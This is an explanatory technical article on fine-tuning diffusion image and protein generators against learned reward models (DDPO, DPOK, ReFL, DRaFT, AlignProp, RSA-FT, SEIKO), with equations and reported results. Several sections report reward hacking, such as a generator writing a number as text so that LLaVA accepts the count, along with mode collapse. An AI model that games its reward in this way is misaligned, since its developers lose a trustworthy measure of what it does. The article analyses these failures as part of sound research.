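# Online fine-tuning of diffusion models with reward models, and how it fails

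## How a reward model is used to fine-tune a diffusion model

A diffusion model turns random noise into a sample, such as an image or a protein sequence, by removing the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, for example, generates images from text prompts this way. Developers first train the model to imitate a large dataset, which for images usually consists of pictures and captions from the internet. People then want more specific results, such as attractive pictures, pictures that match the prompt exactly or, in biology, RNA sequences that cells translate efficiently. Online fine-tuning trains the model further towards such a goal. The diffusion model generates samples, a learned function called a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the diffusion model's weights to make high-scoring samples more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated diffusion model.

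Researchers began applying this recipe to large image models in 2023, borrowing much of it from work on language models. Critics have noted that reward models make errors, which training tends to amplify, and that the fine-tuned generator loses variety.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

To pre-train a diffusion model, developers take a sample from the dataset, add a random amount of Gaussian noise and train a neural network to predict the noise they added. Generation runs in the opposite direction. It starts from pure noise, xₙ, where n is the number of steps, and at each step draws a slightly cleaner version from a normal distribution:

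xₜ₋₁ ~ N( μ_θ(xₜ, t, c), vₜ·I )

Here xₜ is the partly denoised sample with t steps to go, x₀ is the finished sample, c is the condition (for an image model, the text prompt), θ is the network's weights, and μ_θ is the mean that the network computes. The variance vₜ sets how much new randomness enters at that step, and the identity matrix I means that it enters each coordinate independently. Flow-matching models, a newer branch of the family, learn a velocity that carries noise towards data, and their usual sampler has no randomness after the starting point. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced that sampler with a random one that matches the original's distribution at every step, so the description above also fits these models.

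A trainer who wants to make a good image more likely would like to know how likely it is now. For a diffusion model nobody can compute that number exactly, because the same finished image can arise along endlessly many denoising paths and its probability is an integral over all of them. Each single step, however, is a normal distribution with a simple formula. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, made use of this by describing denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism of reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The parts correspond as follows:

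- The state is the triple (c, t, xₜ): the prompt, the step number and the current noisy sample.
- The action is the next, cleaner sample xₜ₋₁.
- The policy, meaning the rule that assigns a probability to each action, is the denoising step p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c).
- The reward is r(x₀, c) at the final step and zero at every step before it.

The rewards along a path add up to the score of the finished sample, so the goal is the same as before, but every probability that the algorithm needs now has a formula. However, each path gets only one score for all its steps (50 in the experiments of Black and colleagues), and that score doesn't show which step made the picture good. Policy-gradient methods use only this score and make every step of a high-scoring path more likely, while reward backpropagation sends the reward model's gradient back through the steps.

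### Where the score comes from

Some rewards need no learning. Black and colleagues trained one generator to produce images with small JPEG files, a property that captions hardly ever mention and that a prompt therefore cannot request. Human approval has no such formula, and developers have to estimate it from data. The usual data are comparisons: a person sees two images for the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into scores. In the form that Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give as standard, the probability that a person prefers image a to image b for prompt c is

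P(a preferred to b | c) = σ( r(a, c) − r(b, c) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where r is the reward model. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the weights of r to minimise the average of −log σ( r(winner, c) − r(loser, c) ) over the dataset. This loss is large when the model has put the rejected image well ahead and close to zero when it has put the chosen image well ahead. Only differences within a prompt enter the formula. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing, and so the comparisons alone give no ground for ranking an image of a horse against an image of a teapot.

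A handful of reward models recur in the research:

- The LAION aesthetic predictor is a linear function of an image's CLIP embedding (CLIP is a network that maps images and texts to vectors in a shared space), which its makers fitted to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, with artwork making up most of the highest-rated images.
- ImageReward learned from people's comparisons of generated images, about 130,000 pairs.
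- PickScore also learned from human comparisons, on a large scale, and its single number covers both fidelity to the prompt and visual quality.
- HPS, the Human Preference Score, is a series of preference models, of which HPSv3 builds on a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) and learned from more than a million pairs.
- Detector-based rewards involve no preferences: for GenEval, a benchmark of prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes", a program runs an object detector on the image and checks objects, counts, colours and positions.

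The preference pairs used to train these reward models can also be used to train the generator directly, without a reward model. *Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, 2026) reviews methods that do this.

Su and colleagues measured how often reward models agree with human choices between pairs of images from the ImageReward test set, where guessing would be right half the time. PickScore agreed in 61.6% of pairs, ImageReward in 65.1%, HPSv2 in 65.7% and HPSv3 in 66.8%. People disagree about such pairs too, so 100% is not a realistic ceiling. In a second test, which doesn't depend on taste, Su and colleagues checked whether each model scored a correct description of an image above an incorrect one. On questions about where objects are, ImageReward was right 52.0% of the time, PickScore 50.6% and HPSv2 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. HPSv3 reached 85.9%, but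 the vision-language model it was trained from had reached 97.0%, so training on preferences had made it worse at matching descriptions to images.

Because of these gaps, we need to distinguish between the target reward, which is what the trainer wants (such as human approval or a laboratory measurement), and the proxy reward, which is the score that training maximises instead.

### The objective and its solution

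Suppose that training maximised the expected score and nothing else. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, proved that the best possible generator would then produce, for each prompt, only the single image with the highest score. (If several images tie for first place, any mixture of them does equally well.) To prevent this, and to keep the generator near the images on which its pre-training was good, most methods add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the generator as it was before fine-tuning. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) calls the result the canonical objective of post-training:

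maximise E[ r(x, c) ] − β · KL( p_θ(x | c) ‖ p_ref(x | c) )

E[·] is the average over prompts c and over samples x that the current generator produces for them. p_θ(x | c) is the probability that this generator produces x for the prompt c, and p_ref(x | c) is the same probability for the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( p_θ / p_ref ) over the current generator's samples. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the generator concentrates on samples that the reference model rarely produces. The positive number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Some papers write it as α or λ.

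This objective has an exact solution, which Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, take as the target distribution of fine-tuning:

p_opt(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp( r(x, c) / β ) / Z(c)

The optimal probability of each sample, p_opt, is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(c), the sum (or integral) of these products over all samples, so that the probabilities add up to one. This is optimal because, for any distribution q, the objective for a given prompt equals β·log Z(c) − β·KL( q ‖ p_opt ). The first term does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means q = p_opt.

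With a very large β, the formula returns the reference model, and as β shrinks towards zero, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring samples. If two samples are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability at a given β depends only on the difference in their rewards, and a difference of β makes the higher-scoring one e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other. A sample with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability, whatever its reward. The trainer supplies r, so if r scores one kind of image too highly, the ideal solution produces too many images of that kind even when the optimiser works perfectly.

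Real training only approximates this ideal. The KL penalty on finished images involves the same intractable probabilities as before, so practical methods instead sum a penalty over the denoising steps. When the two models have equal variances at a step, the penalty for that step is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2vₜ. The sum is never smaller than the penalty on the finished images. Uehara and colleagues show in their tutorial that a generator that is optimal under the summed penalty still samples exactly from p_opt if training can change the distribution of the starting noise as well as the denoising steps. The match may not be exact when that distribution is fixed, as it is in the work of Black and colleagues, who always draw the noise from the same normal distribution.

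Choosing β also takes trial and error. Jena and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL produced high-quality images at β = 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and, with the same reward model, did best at 0.1. Each value they tried required a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours.

### Two meanings of "online"

In most of this literature, "online" means that the samples are generated during training, while offline training uses a dataset collected beforehand. In each round of Flow-GRPO, for example, the current generator produces new images, and a fixed scorer (PickScore or the GenEval detector) rates them. No person looks at the new images, and the main resource needed is computing time.

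"Online" can also refer to the feedback. In *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) object that earlier methods assume a static reward model and don't allow for new queries of the target reward during training. In each round of their method, SEIKO, the current generator produces samples, a person or a laboratory supplies the target reward for them, and the program refits the reward model to all the feedback so far. The generator then trains against the refitted reward model, without new feedback until the next round. Fresh feedback can also update the generator directly, without a reward model.

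A feedback query is one request for the target reward on one sample or pair, and feedback efficiency is how good the generator becomes for a given number of queries. Queries are scarce when each answer requires a wet-lab experiment. Published experiments often use a program in place of the person or laboratory. For example, Black and colleagues report one result after 20,000 reward queries, all to the LAION predictor.

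The two arrangements differ in whether the reward model's errors can be corrected. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model fitted to a finite set of human preferences is accurate only near its training data. Fine-tuning can quickly move the generator away from that data. A fixed reward model receives no new information to correct its scores there, whereas fresh feedback can correct them because it covers the samples the generator has begun to produce.

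### Guidance leaves the weights alone

A reward model can also steer a generator without fine-tuning. In classifier guidance, as described in a tutorial by Uehara and colleagues, the weights stay frozen and the sampler adds a gradient term to the mean of each denoising step, shifting it towards samples with the wanted property. A cruder method is to generate many samples and keep the one with the highest score, which works well only if the frozen model already produces good samples fairly often.

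Black and colleagues compared guidance with fine-tuning on one prompt, "wolf", using the LAION predictor both as the guide and as the training reward. Across 50 images, the unmodified model scored 5.95 on average, the guided model 6.14 and the fine-tuned model 6.63. A guided image took almost two minutes to generate on one GPU, while an image from the fine-tuned model took four seconds, not counting the earlier training. A single prompt is weak evidence of the size of the gap, and the comparison used only the predictor's scores, with no human judgement of the images.

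### Reward hacking and mode collapse

Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the target reward falls. Black and colleagues found a clear case when they used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to describe each generated image and rewarded agreement between the description and the prompt. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the image as text, which LLaVA accepted. One image shows the text "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

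He and colleagues formally define a proxy as hackable if some generator that maximises the proxy's expected value has a lower expected target reward than the reference model. This definition concerns generators that fully maximise the proxy. Experimenters stop training earlier and can seldom measure the target reward on a large scale, so they look at held-out metrics, which are scores not used in training. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), for instance, takes a rise in CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image fits its text, as a sign that its gains on GenEval do not come from hacking. However, a held-out metric is also a proxy, and it provides only weak evidence if it misses the same flaws as the training reward.

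Mode collapse is the loss of whole kinds of valid output, so that the samples for a prompt look alike. It matters more for images than for many language tasks because, as *TMPO* (2026) observes, a question may have one right answer, while a prompt has many plausible pictures with different compositions, layouts and scenes. Jena and colleagues, like *TMPO*, treat this loss of diversity as part of reward hacking, but it can arise without any error in the reward model, so a better reward model would not remove it. Jena and colleagues prove that unpenalised training ends in a single image for any reward function, including one that matches human judgement perfectly.

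Flow-GRPO reports collapse without measured reward hacking. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with no KL penalty, all their held-out scores rose, including the aesthetic score (from 5.39 to 6.15) and ImageReward (from 0.87 to 1.24). Yet the outputs converged on one style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues suspect that their quality metrics overlap with PickScore, so quality may have declined undetected. A toy experiment by He and colleagues avoids this uncertainty because its reward is known exactly. That reward has several separate peaks, but the generator still collapsed when β was small.

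Hacking without collapse is harder to document. The turtles are a clear hack, but Black and colleagues did not measure variety in that run. A study by He and colleagues did measure it, training the same Stable Diffusion model on GenEval with a method that gives extra weight to good images unlike their neighbours. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, and diversity, the average distance between feature vectors of images for one prompt, rose from 21.84 to 24.95, while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 9.27. If HPSv3 stands in for the target reward, this is reward hacking, and it happened while the images became more varied. But ImageReward rose from 0.83 to 0.95 in the same run, so by that measure there was no hacking.

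## Stable Diffusion trained on an aesthetic score: DDPO and DRaFT

The two basic ways to fine-tune an image generator on a learned score, policy gradients and backpropagation from the reward model, both date from 2023. ReFL, published in April, backpropagated a reward model's gradient through a single denoising step of Stable Diffusion. DDPO and DPOK, published in May, used policy gradients. DRaFT and AlignProp, published in September and October, backpropagated the reward gradient through many steps. DDPO and DRaFT are the easiest pair to compare because both fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic predictor with the same 45 prompts, each naming a common animal.

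### DDPO learns from the score alone

*Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) credits DDPO and DPOK, along with one other paper, with first describing denoising as a decision process. Both built on a slightly earlier method by Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee, who used a policy gradient to make a diffusion model work in fewer steps. Their reward came from a discriminator, a network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. Black and colleagues extended the idea to any reward. Each round of their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), has four stages:

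1. The current generator produces 256 images in 50 steps each, and the program stores every intermediate image along with the finished one.
2. The reward model scores the finished images. From each score the program subtracts the running average for the same prompt, then divides by the running standard deviation. The result, A, is positive for an image that is better than usual for its prompt and negative for a worse one.
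3. For every denoising step, the program computes the change in the weights that would make the step more likely, and multiplies it by the A of the finished image.
4. The program updates the weights four times, using 64 of the images each time, and corrects for the fact that the images come from the generator as it was at the start of the round.

In symbols, the direction of the update in stage 3 is the average over images of

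Σₜ A · ∇_θ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

Because each step is a normal distribution with mean μ_θ and variance vₜ, the gradient of its log-probability is (xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ)/vₜ multiplied by the derivative of μ_θ with respect to the weights. The difference xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ is the random noise that the sampler added at that step. DDPO therefore moves the mean towards the noise added while generating high-scoring images and away from the noise added while generating low-scoring ones. Most of that noise had little effect on the score, so DDPO has to average over many images to isolate the part that did.

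The correction in stage 4 multiplies each step's term by the ratio p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c), where p_old is the generator that produced the images. A step that has become twice as likely under the new weights counts double. These ratios become unreliable as the two generators drift apart, so DDPO uses a safeguard from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A step stops contributing once its ratio has moved more than a set distance from 1 in the direction the update favours. Black and colleagues had to set this distance to 0.0001, which is very small for reinforcement learning.

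"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which repeats ordinary denoising training on the generator's own images and gives more weight to those with high scores. DDPO reached higher rewards on all three tasks, which rewarded small JPEG files, large JPEG files and aesthetic quality. As training raised the aesthetic score, the generator's output changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings, probably because the images rated highest in the aesthetic predictor's training data were mostly artwork. The higher scores carried over to animals that were not in the training prompts and, less strongly, to everyday objects such as toasters and chairs.

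A policy gradient can only reinforce successes that the generator already produces. Before training, Stable Diffusion never generated a correct image for "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues point out that this prompt would probably not have improved if they had trained on it alone. It improved because they trained on easier prompts at the same time.

### DPOK adds a KL penalty

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used almost the same policy gradient and added a KL penalty summed over the denoising steps. To save computation, its gradient omits the effect that changing the weights has on the penalty by changing which noisy images the generator passes through.

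They tested the penalty by training on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", with ImageReward as the reward. Without the penalty, some images had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, both the ImageReward and LAION aesthetic scores were high. On larger sets of prompts, the penalised method raised ImageReward and left the aesthetic score almost unchanged. For example, on 104 MS-COCO captions, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.43.

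Fan and colleagues also tested whether training on newly generated images makes a difference. They trained one model on 20,000 images from the original generator, weighted by reward, and another online on the same number of new images. Eight human raters preferred the online model's images for both quality and fidelity to the prompt.

It is less clear whether short runs need the penalty. Black and colleagues trained DDPO on DPOK's four main prompts without a penalty and obtained higher scores than DPOK had reported, although DPOK had trained a separate model for each prompt. For "four wolves in the park", the unpenalised model's aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries, a kind of decline that a penalty should prevent. Black and colleagues cite work on language models suggesting that a KL penalty may do no more than stopping early. They stopped early themselves, by eye, and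 took their sample images from the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate.

### ReFL and DRaFT send the gradient back

A reward model is usually a neural network, so a computer can calculate how its score would change with each pixel. DDPO and DPOK discard this information. Reward backpropagation uses it, and continues the calculation through the sampler to the generator's weights. If the sampler adds no noise after the starting point, each image is a fixed function of the one before it, and the chain rule gives

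∇_θ r = Σₜ (∂r/∂x₀) · (∂x₀/∂x₁) · … · (∂xₜ₋₂/∂xₜ₋₁) · (∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ)

The first factor measures how the finished image affects the score. The middle factors measure how each image depends on the noisier one before it, and the last measures how the weights directly affect the output of step t. For the final denoising step, t = 1, only the first and last factors remain.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, avoided multiplying derivatives across all the denoising steps. A denoising network can predict the finished image from a partly denoised one, and they tracked how the ImageReward model scored these predictions over 40 steps. Up to step 15 all the predictions scored badly, but after step 30 the scores generally distinguished good images from bad ones. Their method, ReFL (reward feedback learning), therefore denoises without tracking gradients up to a random point in the last ten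 steps. It then takes one more step with gradients, predicts the finished image and backpropagates the gradient of its score through that one step. To limit overfitting, ReFL also uses the original training loss on real images. In a human evaluation with real users' prompts, its images beat those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons.

Following the whole chain requires far more memory, because the computer needs the network's internal values at every step. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp. The researchers estimated that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one image at a time takes about 20 GB, and a 50-step chain about 1 TB. They halved the memory with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here with 800,000 parameters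 instead of 800 million. Adding gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the internal values and recomputes the others when needed, reduced the requirement to 15 GB but doubled the processing for each training step. The researchers later withdrew the AlignProp preprint, after a paper on video generators, *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (2024), subsumed it.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used the same two techniques in DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning). They then found that the full chain, which they had made affordable, worked worse than a short piece of it. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 and let the gradient pass through only the last K of the 50 steps:

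| Steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 score on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0.2695 |
| 50 | 0.3033 |
| 30 | 0.3116 |
| 10 | 0.3431 |
| 5 | 0.3500 |
| 1 | 0.3467 |
| 1, with re-noised copies (DRaFT-LV) | 0.3536 |

The likely cause is that the chain rule multiplies many factors together. If each factor enlarges the gradient a little, fifty of them enlarge it enormously, and Clark and colleagues measured gradients that exploded as K grew. Capping the size of the gradient helped the 50-step version but did not close the gap. Beyond about 30 steps, the short and long gradients were also almost at right angles, so the short one is not just an approximation of the long one.

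Training on the last step alone can change more than fine details because the network uses the same weights at every step, so what it learns at the end also affects the beginning. When Clark and colleagues switched on the trained LoRA matrices for only the last few steps of sampling, the images changed little. The images changed substantially once the matrices were active for the last 10 to 20 steps.

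DRaFT-LV, the low-variance version in the last row, adds fresh noise to two copies of the finished image, denoises each in one step and sums the reward gradients. It learned about twice as fast as the plain one-step version, with about 10% more computation.

The 2023 papers disagree about truncation. Xu and colleagues reported that training through only the last step was very unstable and gave bad results, whereas Clark and colleagues found that it slightly outperformed their own implementation of ReFL. The training set-ups differed in several ways, and neither paper isolates the cause. Prabhudesai and colleagues objected that a fixed cut-off favours the late steps, which mostly determine fine detail, over the early ones, which determine what the picture contains. AlignProp therefore chooses at random, for each update, how many steps to train through, between 0 and 50. However, the one-step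 gradient can also affect content. After a longer DRaFT-LV run on a mixture of rewards, the generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original model did so less than half the time.

To avoid computing the chain, Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (SERF), replaced the whole product of middle factors with the identity, as if a change to a noisy image carried over unaltered to the finished one. SERF computes the reward gradient on a finished image, adds fresh noise to that image and trains the network to predict the reference model's velocity plus the reward gradient. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and HPSv2.1, they found that SERF gave better trade-offs between training reward, held-out scores and diversity than four gradient-based baselines, including DRaFT-LV.

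### A number or a gradient

Policy gradients work with any numerical reward, whether it comes from a person, a laboratory or a black-box program. This is why they are still used, for instance in Flow-GRPO, which scores each image against a group of others for the same prompt. Reward backpropagation needs the reward's derivative with respect to every pixel, which no person can supply. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that a neural network such as ImageReward therefore has to stand in for human preference.

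DRaFT needs a differentiable reward, which sometimes means changing the reward itself. DDPO could reward small JPEG files directly. Standard JPEG software has no usable gradient, so Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of the compression and rewarded images that changed little when compressed and decompressed. The resulting images were similar to DDPO's, with plain backgrounds and simple shapes, although the reward was no longer based on file size.

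In return, the reward gradient shows how to change every coordinate of the image to raise the score. A policy gradient uses only one score per image, so its estimates vary widely from batch to batch. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised the LAION score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. They used a new DDPO run from Black and colleagues, because the first published aesthetic results had come from code with a bug. The new run reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. A small DRaFT run used 2,000 updates of four images each, or 8,000 images.

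Some of that gap may come from other training settings. In the main DDPO experiments, Black and colleagues updated all the weights of the denoising network at a low learning rate, while DRaFT trained LoRA matrices at a learning rate 40 times higher. The comparison also counts one query whether it returns only a score or both a score and its gradient. If people answer the queries, they give only scores, so reward backpropagation must first use some of the queries to fit a reward model, a problem that SEIKO addresses.

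### Over-optimised images and lost variety

Both teams reported that training for too long made the images worse. DDPO's run that rewarded large JPEG files, and therefore images that are hard to compress, eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognisable content. Clark and colleagues trained on a similar reward and got strong textures that obscured the subject, as well as an octopus with more than eight arms. A CLIP reward for agreement between image and text kept rising while the images got worse.

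The gradient-based methods also lost variety on the aesthetic predictor, first improving the images and then converging on very similar high-scoring ones. In a more extreme case, AlignProp's generator produced the same image for every prompt within two training epochs when trained with the full 50-step gradient. AlignProp shortens the chain at random mainly for this reason.

Clark and colleagues call this collapse reward hacking and take it as a sign of deficient reward models. That is only part of the explanation, because Jena and colleagues later proved that even a perfect reward would not prevent the collapse. The results of the attempted fixes are consistent with that proof. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor, so that the diffusion model could not exploit a fixed quirk, did not prevent the collapse. A bonus for differences between images in the same batch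 restored some variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and made the images overly stylised.

Training on one reward model also brought limited gains on another. One-step DRaFT raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077 when trained on HPSv2, but by only 0.018 when trained on PickScore. The best remedy Clark and colleagues found was to scale down the LoRA matrices after training, for example by a factor of 0.75, which moves the generator partway back to the original. When they trained on HPSv2, this preserved PickScore better than early stopping or a KL penalty did.

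### Does access to the gradient make hacking easier?

Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that alter the classifier's answer but not what a person sees. Attackers usually find these changes by following the classifier's gradient, and reward backpropagation follows a reward model's gradient in much the same way. Clark and colleagues showed that DRaFT can be used for such attacks. They prompted the generator for a mouse and rewarded it when a standard classifier labeled the image a cat, and it drew mouse shapes with cat-like textures. A policy gradient learns only from images that the generator happens to produce, so it should be less likely to find a narrow spike in the reward.

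Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR conference, blame reward hacking on such spikes. They define the sharpness of a reward model r as the average, over generated images x, of

r(x) − min r(x + ε), over all changes ε of size less than ρ

A reward's sharpness is how far the score can fall after a small change to the image. It is estimated by taking a single step of length ρ against the reward gradient. For small ρ, the fall is roughly ρ times the gradient's magnitude, so the reward is sharp wherever tiny changes to the image move the score a lot.

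To test the idea, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2 and tracked sharpness throughout the run. Sharpness correlated negatively with held-out scores (−0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward). This is suggestive, but it cannot show that sharpness caused the scores to decline, because many things change together during one training run.

The proposed remedy, RSA-FT, leaves the reward model unchanged but changes where the program evaluates its gradient. At each update, the program first finds the small change to the generator's weights that would lower the reward fastest, and generates the image with those altered weights. It then shifts the image slightly in the direction that lowers its score. Finally, it computes the reward gradient at this worst-case point and applies it to the original weights. The generator therefore gains little from a high score that disappears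 under either small change. The method requires extra gradient computation at every update.

Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four methods that use reward gradients, including DRTune, a more recent one. All of them trained on HPSv2. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts, without and then with RSA-FT, were:

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
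| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.903 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 1.452 |

Every score improved. Adding RSA-FT to ReFL and DRTune on the larger Stable Diffusion XL also improved every score. The clearest sign of reward hacking in the table is AlignProp's PickScore, which fell below the original model's while its HPSv2.1 score rose, and RSA-FT reversed that fall.

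RSA-FT improved the results, but it is less certain why. If it worked only by preventing reward hacking, the training reward should have risen less than before, but it rose more in every case. RSA-FT may therefore also help by optimising the reward better, especially for AlignProp, which had gained little from training without it. Without RSA-FT, ReFL and DRTune had the highest training rewards and also the highest held-out scores, so stronger optimisation had not yet led to reward hacking that these metrics could detect.

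The experiment also leaves out policy-gradient methods such as DDPO, which can hack a reward without using its gradient. DDPO produced both the pure noise and the mislabelled turtles from reward scores alone. Training with the reward gradient reaches high scores with far fewer images, so problems can appear earlier in a run. Testing whether it also produces worse images at the same score would require training both kinds of method to an equal reward and asking people to compare the results.

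## SEIKO: high scores from a limited number of queries

DDPO could make 50,000 queries because a program answered them, but a laboratory may be able to measure only a few hundred proteins. Protein engineers usually work in cycles, as *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* (2025) describes. They measure some sequences, fit a statistical model to the results, use its predictions and its uncertainty to choose the next sequences, and repeat. SEIKO (optimistic fine-tuning of diffusion with KL constraint) fine-tunes diffusion models in a similar cycle. Uehara and colleagues presented it at ICML 2024 and designed it to minimise the number of queries rather than computing time.

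SEIKO starts with a pretrained generator, a limited number of queries and no labelled samples. In one experiment, it searches among sequences of 237 amino acids. About 10³⁰⁸ such sequences are possible, and most would not work as proteins. Uehara and colleagues therefore use the pretrained generator to indicate which samples are feasible, such as natural-looking images or plausible proteins, and try to explore only those.

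### One round of the loop

Uehara and colleagues add an uncertainty estimate and two KL penalties to the basic loop of sampling, querying, refitting and training. Each time they refit the reward model by least squares, they also compute the uncertainty estimate, which is large for samples unlike those in the data. They then train the generator on the sum of the predicted reward and this estimate, with the KL penalties. They use reward backpropagation for this step, though PPO-style training would also work.

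### A bonus for uncertainty

A generator trained on the refitted reward model alone would move towards whatever had scored well in a small dataset, so the next queries would mostly test similar samples. If the first few hundred queries missed the region with the best samples, nothing in the reward model's training data would lead it to score those samples highly, and the loop might never reach them.

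SEIKO's remedy is optimism, an idea from research on bandits, which are problems where a learner must find the best option by trying options and observing the results. Optimism means scoring each sample at the top of its plausible range. A sample with a high optimistic score may turn out to be good. If it doesn't, querying it corrects the estimate and lowers the score. For this to work, the uncertainty estimate g must be at least as large as the reward model's error on every feasible sample, so that the model's prediction plus g is never below the target reward.

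For a reward model that is linear in a list of d features, φ(x), the bonus is

g(x) = C · min( 1, √( φ(x)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ φ(x) ) )

Σ is the sum of φφᵀ over all samples queried so far, λ is a small positive constant that also regularises the reward model, and C sets the scale. Uehara and colleagues recommend the last layer of a neural network as the features.

Suppose there are two features, λ = 1 and C = 1, and the 99 samples queried so far all have feature vectors of length 1 along the first feature. Σ + λI then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new sample of length 1 along the first feature gets a bonus of √(1/100) = 0.1, and one along the second gets √(1/1) = 1. If the reward model predicts 0.7 for the first sample and, for lack of data, 0 for the second, their optimistic scores are 0.8 and 1, so the generator moves towards the unexplored feature. If three queries there return 0.2 each, the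 regularised prediction becomes 3 × 0.2 / (3 + 1) = 0.15 and the bonus drops to √(1/4) = 0.5. The second feature's score is then 0.65, below the first feature's 0.8.

The bootstrap alternative suits reward models that are neural networks throughout. The program draws several new datasets at random from the collected data, with replacement, so each one omits some samples and repeats others. It trains a separate reward model on each dataset and uses the highest prediction as the optimistic score. The predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. The experiments used three or four models. Uehara and colleagues call this version Bootstrap and the one with the linear bonus UCB, for upper confidence bound.

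Optimism relies on the next round of queries to correct scores that are too high. GARDO, which works without such queries, penalises uncertain samples instead.

### How the two KL penalties combine

In round i, the ideal generator is the distribution p that solves

maximise E[ fᵢ(x) ] − α · KL( p ‖ p_pre ) − β · KL( p ‖ pᵢ₋₁ )

Here fᵢ is the optimistic reward (the refitted reward model plus the bonus), p_pre is the pretrained generator's distribution, and pᵢ₋₁ is the distribution from the previous round. The weight α does what β did in the canonical objective, and β now weights the second penalty. The first penalty keeps the generator near feasible samples, while the second limits how far it can move in response to a single refit.

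Together, the two penalties amount to one penalty, of weight α + β, for moving away from a weighted geometric average of p_pre and pᵢ₋₁. The solution therefore has the familiar exponential form, which Uehara and colleagues give as their first theorem:

pᵢ ∝ pᵢ₋₁^(β/(α+β)) · p_pre^(α/(α+β)) · exp( fᵢ / (α+β) )

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one". For their guarantee, Uehara and colleagues increase β from round to round. Their proof sets it to (i − 1)α in round i, although the printed theorem has the index off by one. With this schedule α + β = iα, and the first two rounds give

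p₁ ∝ p_pre · exp( f₁ / α )

p₂ ∝ p₁^(1/2) · p_pre^(1/2) · exp( f₂ / 2α ) ∝ p_pre · exp( (f₁ + f₂) / 2α )

The same step works in every later round. If pᵢ₋₁ is the pretrained distribution tilted by the average of the first i − 1 optimistic rewards, then raising it to the power (i − 1)/i and multiplying by the other two factors gives

pᵢ ∝ p_pre · exp( (f₁ + … + fᵢ) / (iα) )

The ideal generator in round i is thus the pretrained one tilted by the average of the optimistic rewards so far. A single bad refit has limited influence because the newest reward model counts for only 1/i of the average. But the first reward model, which had the least data, always counts as much as the latest one.

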